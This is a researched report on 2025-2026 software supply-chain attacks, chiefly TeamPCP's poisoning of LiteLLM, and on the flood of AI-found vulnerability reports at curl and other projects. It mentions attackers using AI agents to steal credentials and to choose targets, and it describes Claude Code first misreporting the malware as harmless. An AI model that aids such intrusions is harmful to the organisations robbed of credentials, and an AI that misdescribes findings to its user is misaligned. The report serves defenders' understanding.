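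Criminals connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, also used defenders' own channels. One appeared to search for information about targets in reports on HackerOne, a site where researchers submit software flaws to companies, and claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker was also extorting. Speed was also a problem. In one supply-chain theft, attackers used AI agents for nearly all of the work and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, less time than many teams need to agree on what a warning should contain.

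### Minus seven days

Mandiant estimated that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was released. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages include only flaws known to have been exploited, and they count days before the patch as negative.

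The average time from patch to first exploitation can be negative even if attackers exploit only a minority of flaws before a patch exists. The calculation leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and even among exploited flaws, a few early attacks can outweigh many late ones. If attackers first exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it, the average is minus seven days, although prompt patching could have helped in eight of the ten cases.

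The average time to exploitation can also make attackers look slower than they are. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported that, of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied, attackers in 2023 exploited 97 before a patch was available, yet the average was still five days after the patch.

Recent averages also come out too low because late attacks haven't happened yet. If the ten invented flaws were joined by an eleventh, first exploited two years after its patch, the average would rise from minus 7 days to plus 60. As this example shows, leaving out late attacks can push an average below zero when some of the times are negative. StackHawk (2026), a security company discussing a similar tracker, acknowledges the bias but wrongly argues that it can only pull an average toward zero. Old figures have a different problem. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*,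 also writing about a different tracker, notes that almost nobody kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018.

The spread is more informative than the average. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) looked at 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. It counted from the day the flaw's public record appeared, which can differ from the day of the patch:

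| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

More than three quarters of these attacks began after the vulnerability was published, and almost a third began over a year later. The share exploited by publication day had fallen from 29 percent in 2025, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* concludes from VulnCheck's data that exploitation is getting faster overall. Patching is still worthwhile, but it cannot help the first victims of a zero-day, who depend on somebody detecting the intrusion and warning the others.

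Those warnings are slow. In 2025, organizations that discovered a break-in themselves did so after a median of about nine days, while those that heard from outsiders took 25 days, up from 11 the year before. Meanwhile, some criminals who specialize in breaking in now pass their access to partners within a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. They do this by installing the partner's software during the break-in, which requires no AI. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and most of the drop in the average since 2018 came before AI agents could do much hacking.

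### CERT-EU tests its own defenses

CERT-EU treats the minus-seven-day estimate as evidence that exploitation typically comes before a patch, but an average cannot establish that. Its recommendations do not depend on this interpretation. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* contrasts the 30 to 60 days that organizations usually take to install patches with the days that attackers need. It recommends fixing critical flaws in internet-exposed systems within days. Where that is impossible, it recommends restricting access to the system or writing temporary rules to detect and block attacks.

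It also built an AI system to find flaws before attackers do. Several AI agents, each specializing in one kind of flaw, explore a test copy of an application. They receive the whole environment, decide for themselves what to investigate, and record what they learn in a shared knowledge base so other agents can build on it. When the system confirms a flaw, it writes a patch and can submit it for review.

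CERT-EU reports that this system consistently found exploitable flaws in production-grade applications, and says it disclosed all of them privately to the maintainers. The team used publicly available models and did the work before Anthropic announced a stronger flaw-finding model that only selected organizations could use. CERT-EU does not give the number of flaws or false alarms, so readers cannot compare the system with a human tester or calculate how much checking it required.

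CERT-EU sees checking as the defenders' disadvantage, because they have to examine every finding, fix the real ones and make sure the fixes don't break anything, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard the failures. CERT-EU therefore wants people to approve any exploitation or disclosure. It also had staff who usually work separately work together. Threat analysts suggested scenarios for the AI agents to try, and incident responders wrote detection rules based on what the agents did. These rules describe behavior, so they may stay useful longer than a list of domain names.

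### One numbering system for everyone

When CERT-EU warns another team about a flaw, both need to know they mean the same one. Nearly everyone relies on the CVE program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly known flaw a number. CVE-2025-53770, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint. MITRE, which also runs the ATT&CK catalog, runs the CVE program with US government funding.

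On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE program's board that its contract to run the program would expire the next day. Thousands of organizations that had never dealt with MITRE discovered that their scanners, patch lists and warnings depended on it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended the funding for 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a separate CVE Foundation so that the program would no longer depend on one government.

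CIRCL, the Luxembourg team behind MISP, started a decentralized alternative to CVE called GCVE. Each approved organization gets its own prefix and can then number flaws without asking a central body. Existing CVE numbers take the prefix 0, so nobody has to relabel old records. CIRCL still keeps the central list of approved organizations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a European vulnerability database in May 2025, and CIRCL opened one for GCVE in January 2026. Both draw heavily on CVE records.

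The CVE program continued past its 11-month extension. In a July 2026 interview published by FIRST, CISA's Chris Butera said CVE was still the authoritative global system and that more than 500 organizations could now assign CVE numbers, up from 26. Assignment is therefore already decentralized, though most of the program's money still comes from one government.

The alternatives give defenders a fallback if that money stops, but they also create work in the meantime. If one flaw has a CVE number, a GCVE number and a European one, somebody has to verify that all three refer to the same flaw, and a team that searches for only one number may miss a warning filed under another.

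## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026: how volunteers caught a poisoned package

National and industry response teams protect a country or a set of members, but nobody is responsible for protecting everyone who uses a piece of free software. On March 24, 2026, criminals published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a free Python package that lets programs use more than 100 AI models through one interface. The malware copied passwords and access keys from the machines it ran on. Users who had installed the package and independent researchers who were following the gang caught it. The site that distributes Python packages blocked LiteLLM about two and a half hours after the upload.

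### Why one release travels so fast

That site is PyPI, the Python Package Index, a package registry where anyone can publish code for others to use. npm is the equivalent for JavaScript. A typical program relies on many packages, which rely on others in turn, and a tool called an installer fetches them all. Unless a developer has pinned a package to an exact version, the installer usually takes the newest one. Companies' build systems run installers automatically all day, so a new release reaches thousands of machines without anybody choosing it.

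According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, LiteLLM was installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. Between 40 and 50 percent of those installations took the latest version, so a poisoned release would be downloaded 700 to 850 times a minute. Many of the people affected had never chosen LiteLLM and got it as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch, the AI company whose engineer reported the attack, counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which would have accepted the poisoned versions (*LiteLLM Hack*).

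PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most malware arrives as a new project with a misleading name. A poisoned update to an established package is harder to spot because it has the right name and comes from the right account. It also passes the installer's integrity check, which confirms only that the file matches the one PyPI holds.

### The worms of 2025

npm had two large outbreaks in 2025. In September a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud got into more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), which cites reports by two security firms, StepSecurity on September 15 and Socket on September 16. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found the developer's npm login, it added itself to that developer's own packages, published them, and so reached whoever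 installed those.

A second version spread on November 24. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million weekly downloads. The worm could infect up to 100 packages with each stolen login. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido traced the outbreak to a malicious change in one project's code. Each security company had its own list of infected packages, so Datadog merged seven vendors' lists so that users wouldn't have to check each one. The last infected release that Datadog saw came out at 6 p.m. UTC the same day.

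Neither CISA nor Datadog named the worm's author. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) links the worm to TeamPCP, the group that attacked LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) dates the group's activity from "at least December 2025", after both outbreaks, so it is less certain that TeamPCP was responsible for the first two versions than that it used the worm later.

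TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. On March 19, 2026, the group published a poisoned version of Trivy. Companies run Trivy inside their build systems, where it can often read the keys they use to publish their own software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the group then used stolen access to move into npm packages and the tools of another security company, Checkmarx, before reaching PyPI.

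In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame an unpinned copy of Trivy in their build system, which also held long-lived publishing keys. Their explanation is probably broadly right, but Boost Security reports in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* that it found only the clean version of Trivy in the build logs it could inspect. The poisoned version may have run elsewhere, such as on a developer's laptop.

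### March 24, minute by minute

The times below are in UTC and come mainly from Snyk, Boost Security and FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), which reproduces the engineer's conversation with an AI assistant.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The laptop of Callum McMahon, a FutureSearch engineer, downloads 1.82.8 |
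| 11:09 | McMahon forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | The AI assistant finds the malware |
| 11:48 | A user called isfinne posts a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 11:58 | McMahon emails PyPI, and LiteLLM's maintainers two minutes later |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning, then shares it on Reddit |
| 12:36 | A thread opens on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers |
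| 12:44 | Scripted comments start to bury the GitHub warning |
| 12:49 | A hijacked maintainer account closes the GitHub warning |
| 13:11 to 13:38 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM (accounts differ) |
| 15:27 | The poisoned versions are gone, and PyPI lifts the quarantine |

A plugin in McMahon's code editor, Cursor, depended on LiteLLM and fetched the new version six minutes after the upload, without McMahon asking for it. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, but it also started Python itself, so it kept launching copies until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. This was a bug, and the malware might otherwise have stolen the same keys without anyone noticing that day.

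After restarting, McMahon asked Claude Code to investigate. The GTG-1002 spies had misused the same programming agent six months earlier. Claude Code first classified the suspicious commands as "not malware" and attributed them to a runaway loop in its own software, then later to an update to Cursor. McMahon kept asking, and typed in a fragment of code from a phone photo of the frozen screen. A search for that fragment led to a file inside LiteLLM, 27 minutes after the investigation began.

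Before warning anyone, McMahon had Claude Code download a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated environment and inspect it without running it. The copy contained the same file, so the problem was not limited to one laptop. Claude Code also supplied PyPI's security address and drafted the public warning, which took under three minutes to write and publish.

FutureSearch concludes that developers with no security training can now raise the alarm much faster. One success doesn't show how often that works, and the inquiry would have ended if McMahon had accepted the assistant's first answer. Still, the assistant clearly made verification easier for a non-specialist.

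Other people besides McMahon noticed the compromise. Snyk also credits McMahon with the GitHub warning, but it appeared ten minutes before FutureSearch finished its test, and FutureSearch's timeline lists only emails and its own posts. A developer in the Hacker News thread *Tell HN* described finding malicious code in the other version, 1.82.7. Adnan Khan, a researcher watching TeamPCP's Telegram channel, saw the group announce "another large Supply chain attack" and hint at the target's popularity. Another researcher, Rami McCarthy, identified the target as LiteLLM.

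### Forty-six minutes or two and a half hours

Accounts of how long the poisoned versions were available differ by a factor of almost four. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report and 1 hour 12 minutes from then to quarantine (these add up to a minute less, presumably because of rounding). FutureSearch's download study gives 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives "about 40 minutes".

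The short figures cannot be right, because McMahon downloaded the poisoned 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, according to FutureSearch's own transcript. FutureSearch counted from 10:39, when 1.82.7 appeared, to a supposed quarantine at 11:25. LiteLLM also counted from 10:39, and its figure would put the quarantine at about 11:19.

PyPI does not specify which upload it measured its times from. If it was the first, at 10:39, the first report arrived at 11:58, the same minute McMahon emailed, and the quarantine began at about 13:11. If it was the second, the times are 12:11 and 13:24. The match with the email suggests that PyPI measured from the first upload, but PyPI also received 13 reports through a "report as malware" button and may have counted only those. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38, three hours after the first upload.

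The download counts fit together once the clocks are separated:

| Period counted | Version 1.82.7 | Version 1.82.8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 46 minutes (FutureSearch) | 14,532 | 32,464 | 46,996 |
| Whole period of about 152 minutes (PyPI) | not given | not given | over 119,000 |

So the often-repeated figure of 46,996 probably covers less than half of the downloads. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) repeated it the next day as the total for the period when the packages were live. Neither figure is a count of victims, because build systems download the same package repeatedly and other sites copy PyPI's files automatically. Version 1.82.7 was also less dangerous, because its malware ran only if a program loaded one part of LiteLLM.

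The mistake mattered because someone who installed LiteLLM at noon and trusted the 40-minute figure would have concluded they were safe. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice than in its timeline, and told anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

### Burying the warning

The GitHub warning was the first public coordination channel, and the attackers flooded it with comments about an hour after it opened. Snyk counted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds. Boost Security later found that 293 of the thread's 334 comments were noise built from eight phrases, such as "Thanks, that helped!" Readers looking for instructions had to pick out the 41 real comments.

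Boost Security examined all 123 accounts in the flood and found that most seemed to belong to real developers. Three quarters were over two years old, so a rule that blocked new accounts would have missed most of them. Boost infers that TeamPCP had stolen the developers' logins. It had also sampled 95 accounts from a similar flood during the Trivy attack, and 89 of them appeared again in this one.

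At 12:49 the attackers used the hijacked account of LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, to close the thread. They then used it to make 70 of the company's private code repositories public. Flooding a thread only makes it hard to use, but closing it took one click and might have led readers to think the maintainers had dismissed the warning.

Closing and spamming the GitHub thread did not affect the people who could stop the downloads. PyPI had received McMahon's email 46 minutes before the spam began, and it took reports through its own site. The Hacker News thread had opened eight minutes before the spam and gained 324 points. FutureSearch updated its post at 13:03 to explain that somebody had closed and spammed the GitHub thread, and others later opened a clean one.

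Having several channels helped here because different people controlled them. One stolen account could close every thread on LiteLLM's GitHub page, so three threads there would have added little protection, but that account could not remove the warning on Reddit. A project should therefore tell its users in advance where to look if its main channel fails.

Moving the discussion made it harder to know whom to believe. Dholakia answered questions on Hacker News under another name. On GitHub, a newly created account posted a selfie with a handwritten sign reading "THIS IS ME 24/03/2026". Boost Security couldn't tell whether this was the real chief executive, locked out of the old account, or an attacker mocking the investigation. A user in the Python community forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* collected links and asked whether any of it was true, partly because PyPI by then showed only the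 clean version.

Coopersmith (2026) relayed the news to oss-security, a long-established mailing list for open-source security, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, more than eight hours after the quarantine. People who relied on that list alone would have learned of the theft too late to avoid it, but in time to change their passwords.

### Reports that count for more

Enforcement fell to PyPI, which can quarantine a project to stop everyone from installing it while staff investigate. To act faster, PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters, who are security researchers who regularly scan new packages. When the reports carry enough combined weight, PyPI quarantines the project automatically.

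The system got a test three days later, when TeamPCP poisoned telnyx, a package for making calls and sending messages.

| | LiteLLM, March 24 | telnyx, March 27 |
|---|---|---|
| First upload (UTC) | 10:39 | 03:51 |
| Upload to first report | 1h 19m | 1h 45m |
| First report to quarantine | 1h 12m | 1h 57m |
| Total exposure time | 2h 32m | 3h 42m |
| What led to the quarantine | User reports and staff review | Trusted reports and an automatic rule |

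The automatic quarantine was the slower of the two. PyPI has not explained why, but an automatic quarantine triggers only after people send enough weighted reports, so its speed depends on how soon they send them. The attackers uploaded the first malicious version of telnyx shortly before midnight in New York, and Endor Labs' *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) found that its malware didn't work. They uploaded a working version 16 minutes later. Without automation, the package might have stayed up until staff were back at work, so two incidents aren't enough to show whether the rule saved time.

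Quarantining the poisoned versions of LiteLLM at the first report, instead of 72 minutes later, would have prevented about 56,000 downloads. This estimate assumes that downloads held steady at their average rate of about 780 a minute.

But a quarantine can also do harm. At 1,700 installations a minute, wrongly blocking LiteLLM for two hours would interrupt about 200,000 of them, including installations of safe older versions. An attacker who can't poison a package might use false reports to get it blocked instead. Weighting reports by account age would not have stopped TeamPCP from doing this, because it had over a hundred stolen developer accounts with long histories, and a stolen trusted account would do even more harm.

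Scanners also make honest mistakes. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless packages, it would produce seven or eight false alarms a day, given about 750 new projects daily. If PyPI required a second scanner with the same error rate to agree, and the two made mistakes independently, false alarms would drop to about one every 13 days. But scanners check for similar warning signs, so they often make the same mistakes, and waiting for a second report takes time.

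The argument for quarantining a package on limited evidence is that a quarantine can be undone. PyPI restored LiteLLM about two hours after blocking it, whereas stolen keys keep working until their owners replace them. That favors a low threshold for quarantining suspicious updates, provided a maintainer can quickly reach someone at PyPI who can lift a mistaken block.

### Waiting three days

Users can also protect themselves with a dependency cooldown, which tells the installer to ignore any release younger than, say, three days. Both attacks were over long before a cooldown of that length would have expired. PyPI recommends cooldowns and also lock files, which record the exact files a project has already accepted. Official LiteLLM server images were not affected because they pinned their packages in this way.

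A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes. PyPI therefore advises users to pair it with a scanner for known flaws, and two popular updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates.

A deeper problem with cooldowns is that somebody has to install each new release first. McMahon found the malware because a plugin without a cooldown downloaded it. Users who wait free ride on those who install immediately, most of whom never agreed to be testers.

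The LiteLLM figures allow a rough estimate of how many users can delay installing new releases before the delay stops protecting them. At the average rate, about 62,000 downloads preceded the first report. Suppose that discovery depends only on the number of downloads. If 90 percent of users had a three-day cooldown, reaching 62,000 downloads would take ten times as long, about 13 hours, and everyone who waited would still be safe. If 99 percent waited, it would take five and a half days, and the cooldown would end before the first report. On this assumption, about 2 percent of users would have to keep installing immediately for the cooldown to protect the rest.

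In this model, cooldowns would reduce downloads only after the first report. If nine in ten users had been waiting, there would have been about 5,600 more downloads in the 72 minutes PyPI took to respond, instead of 56,000.

Researchers can find poisoned packages without relying on victims, by reading a new package's code or installing it on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. A cooldown gives them more time to do so. Security companies have a commercial reason to find these packages early. If most users adopt cooldowns, this scanning becomes more important, and the registries will have to make sure somebody scans even the packages too obscure to interest a company.

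### How much of it was AI

The strongest evidence of AI use that day is from the defenders' side, in McMahon's transcript. On the attackers' side, Snyk reports one AI component, a program called hackerbot-claw that used an AI agent to choose targets automatically. Snyk cites researchers at Aikido, who called the program one of the first uses of an AI agent in a supply-chain attack. This supports the claim that AI played some part in the wider campaign, but it does not show that AI wrote the LiteLLM malware, stole the publishing key or ran the attack on the GitHub thread.

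Ordinary scripts can explain most of what defenders saw. The npm worm that TeamPCP released in March followed fixed rules to check which packages a stolen login could publish, raise their version numbers and upload infected copies. The hijacked account exposed 70 code repositories in 3 minutes and 14 seconds, in alphabetical batches about two seconds apart. The eight recycled comments also suggest a script, since a language model could have written 293 different ones. It could also have argued with investigators, which readers would have had more trouble telling from real discussion.

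The LiteLLM compromise is therefore better evidence about fast, automated attacks than about AI-assisted ones. AI did widen the exposure, however, because AI coding tools and agent frameworks fetch packages on a developer's behalf. LiteLLM listed both among the ways people could have installed the package without knowing.

### After March

In May somebody published the source code of a third version of Shai-Hulud, and TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever used it to carry out the largest attack, measured by downloads of the poisoned packages. Krebs reports that the group also used the contest to recruit people and buy stolen access. On May 11 Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, an attack that researchers named "Mini Shai-Hulud", according to LiteLLM (2026). That month TeamPCP also claimed to have broken into at least 3,800 of GitHub's own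 code repositories through a poisoned extension on an employee's machine.

On August 26 Australian police charged two men from the Perth area, aged 21 and 23. They face 14 offenses between them, according to Martin's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026). The cases are before the courts. The investigation began in April with information from several private security companies, which police called "crucial" at a press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and an old gaming profile, according to Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026). Police estimated that the group may have compromised over 1,000 organizations and stolen more than half a million credentials.

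The arrests came five months after the LiteLLM attack and may not end the campaign. Police described TeamPCP as a highly organized syndicate, but Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group told Krebs that it was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors". If Larsen is right, the attackers, like the defenders, were a loose network that could continue after losing members. The published worm also remains available to people outside the group.

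Technical reforms moved faster. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that lets an approved build process upload packages with short-lived keys, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen one. PyPI announced that pip, the standard Python installer, would support rolling cooldowns from its April release, as another installer, uv, already did. LiteLLM separated its security scans from its publishing system and planned a cooldown for its own dependencies.

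On October 21, 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. This time LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, so checking it would have confirmed only that the package came from LiteLLM's build system. LiteLLM withdrew the version and declared the incident contained the same day, and in November it changed how it signs releases.

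## curl, Linux and the flood of AI-found software flaws

TeamPCP buried the LiteLLM warning on purpose, but most of the people who have flooded open-source maintainers with flaw reports since 2025 are not adversaries. They use AI models to search free software for security flaws and report what they find. An honest report can still take as long to check as a malicious one. Maintainers can't ignore the reports, because attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools and have no reason to report them.

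These reports usually arrive through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately so they can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and most other devices that go online. Stenberg (2026) lists seven people on its security team.

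### From junk to a credible report every day

curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws. Through 2025 it attracted more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in January 2026 and closed it on February 1, as Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) recounts. The project tried taking reports through GitHub, then returned in March to HackerOne, the submission site it had used before.

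Junk reports largely stopped, but the total number of reports doubled. Ending the payments may have deterred some junk, but better models probably explain more of the change. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and Django, described the same shift in a poll.

By early June, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that for each one somebody has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, write a public advisory and keep the finder informed. He already worked 50-hour weeks and was now working more to keep the backlog from growing.

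AI has made some of this work easier, because reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be among the hardest parts to produce. But the reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. The models are poor at telling ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit), and many reports describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. curl can't dismiss reports that look trivial without checking them, because if it refuses a CVE number to a genuine vulnerability, the finder can appeal and somebody else will assign one.

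### How many were real

Published figures for the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities range from under 5 percent to 20 percent. They make more sense in order:

| Period | What the figure covers | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to early 2026 (probably) | Reports during the junk period | under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | Reports after the return to HackerOne | 15 to 16% |
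| Week ending April 11 | 7 reports | 1 (14%) |
| May | 5 findings from a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 1 (20%) |
| June | 22 findings from a week's work by the security firm Trail of Bits | 1 (5%) |
| November | 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 (11%) |

The lowest figure causes the most confusion because Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) presented it as current in July, alongside the doubled volume. It fits the earlier period of junk reports much better. Stenberg wrote that such reports had practically disappeared by spring, and his weekly email (2026) gives a count for one week in April that is consistent with the higher rate.

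The scans are too small to show a trend. If 15 percent of findings were real vulnerabilities, a batch of 22 would contain one or none about one time in seven. Stenberg wrote in an email on June 12, 2026 that most of the other findings in the batch of 22 were bugs or unclear documentation, with a few false positives. The November figure is also low partly because curl had raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

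With twice as many reports and at least three times the share confirmed, curl has at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. Stenberg's forecast for 2026 rose from nearly 50 vulnerabilities in spring to over 70 in June, and by November curl had confirmed 81. At a confirmation rate of 15 or 16 percent, finding 81 would have taken more than 500 reports, or closer to two a day than one. Aisle, a security company whose staff check its AI's findings before sending them, probably explains part of the increase. It found 24 vulnerabilities in a single audit.

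About 43 percent of the reports earlier in the year described what Stenberg calls "just a bug". Including those that described vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten reports pointed to something worth fixing. Credible reports are harder on a small team than junk because the team can't throw most of them away.

### Five weeks without reports

On June 15, curl (2026) announced a "summer of bliss". The project would accept no vulnerability reports from midnight on July 1 until 9 a.m. on August 3, and would ignore any sent by email. One participant in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss* (2026) thought this was a terrible idea, because attackers would know two weeks in advance when nobody would be fixing curl.

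Stenberg reported the results in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored it. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Several other projects also took breaks. The CVE program had warned curl, which assigns its own CVE numbers, that the program's rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the body above curl in the program could step in if necessary, and it never had to.

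Stenberg also thought that worried companies might buy support contracts, since paying customers kept their support during the closure. None did, and he concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But they may also have expected somebody else to deal with any problem, as free riders do.

None of this shows that the pause was safe. People could still find flaws during the pause even though they couldn't report them to curl, and an attacker who found one in July would have kept quiet. When the pause ended, Stenberg wrote that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained an advantage, but that it would be surprising if they had. The pause didn't end the flood either, since reports kept coming all month to other projects where Stenberg is on the security team.

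### The October release

On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, which in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. Running code required so many conditions that a crash was much more likely, so the team did not rate the flaw critical.

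The team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks, to October 14. It announced in advance that the release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them high-severity, but kept the details private. The fix reached the public 29 days after the report. Tong reported the flaw six weeks after curl reopened, so the summer pause probably didn't delay it.

Stenberg was unimpressed by Anthropic's model in May and wrote that almost nobody finds terrible flaws in curl. The September discovery weakens that claim, but one serious flaw among 81 still supports the broader point that most of what AI finds in curl is minor.

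### Linux, OpenSSL and GNOME

Other projects have the same problem. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list for its kernel, the core of the system, "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Because the list is private, people outside it can't check whether somebody has already reported a flaw, which makes the problem worse.

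The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault in August that its security inbox was receiving about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine.

GNOME, which makes a popular desktop for Linux, issued 13 CVE numbers in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 141 in the first nine months of 2026. GNOME (2026) considers AI the main cause of the increase, but notes that its maintainers have also become better at flagging security problems. The rise in 2024 came before the surge that curl and OpenSSL describe. In July GNOME changed its rules for all reports, whether or not AI had written them. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) explains that people rarely disclose their use of AI, and that reports of flaws found without it are now unusual.

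### Project Glasswing and the fixing gap

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could fix the worst flaws before anyone else had a comparable tool.

Anthropic also offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other projects. Stenberg signed a contract, but after he had waited for weeks, someone who already had access ran the scan instead. The model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team confirmed only one, at low severity. It also found about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was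 mostly marketing, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. Those fixes had removed many of the easier bugs before the Mythos scan, so the comparison somewhat understates Mythos's ability.

A restricted release only helps if maintainers use the extra time to fix flaws. In November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent were fixed. In June Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said that under 5 percent of the thousands of validated open-source flaws that had come to light in the preceding months had been fixed.

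The 4,866 may not all be vulnerabilities. In November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 findings in one email, all classified as vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team agreed with five, treated 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the four had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. If maintainers judged the 4,866 the same way, about 540 would be vulnerabilities and 3,900 would be ordinary bugs. Other projects have had less scrutiny than curl, so their share of real vulnerabilities may well be higher.

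curl's maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems by the time Stenberg described the batch later that month. They often had to write the fix themselves, although many of the findings came with a suggested patch. curl is better placed than most projects, because customers and sponsors pay for some of its developers to work full-time.

Some security experts doubt that restricting models will help for long. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that six people writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's policy council argue that general-purpose models keep getting better at finding flaws anyway. curl's experience partly supports this argument, since AI tools that were already available had found more flaws in its code than Mythos did.

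### Pooling the work

Companies and governments responded by offering to sort the reports before they reach maintainers. The Linux Foundation launched one such effort, Akrites, on June 25, 2026, with about 20 founding members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase. The foundation describes a shared security incident response team and a single process for disclosing flaws (Linux Foundation, 2026). Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, so the founders alone should supply roughly 20 to 200.

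Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, described the process to Poireault:

1. Members and AI tools send in reports. Anyone who wants help with a flaw has to include a patch.
2. The response team decides which reports to handle first.
3. It validates the demonstration of each flaw and tests the suggested fix.
4. With help from an AI model, it merges reports of the same flaw.
5. It sets a period of secrecy that follows the affected project's own policy.
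6. Its engineers give the patch to the project's maintainers for review.
7. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainers have accepted the patch and the secrecy period has ended.

If nobody actively maintains an important package, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself. Robinson estimates that between 16 and 40 percent of open-source projects are retired or abandoned but still in use.

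Athena, which the software company Chainguard introduced in mid-June, mainly serves Chainguard's customers. Banks had told the company that AI models were finding flaws in their software that the banks could not fix. Athena pools such findings and removes duplicates before disclosing them. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told SecurityWeek that the aim was to have a fix in place before a flaw becomes public.

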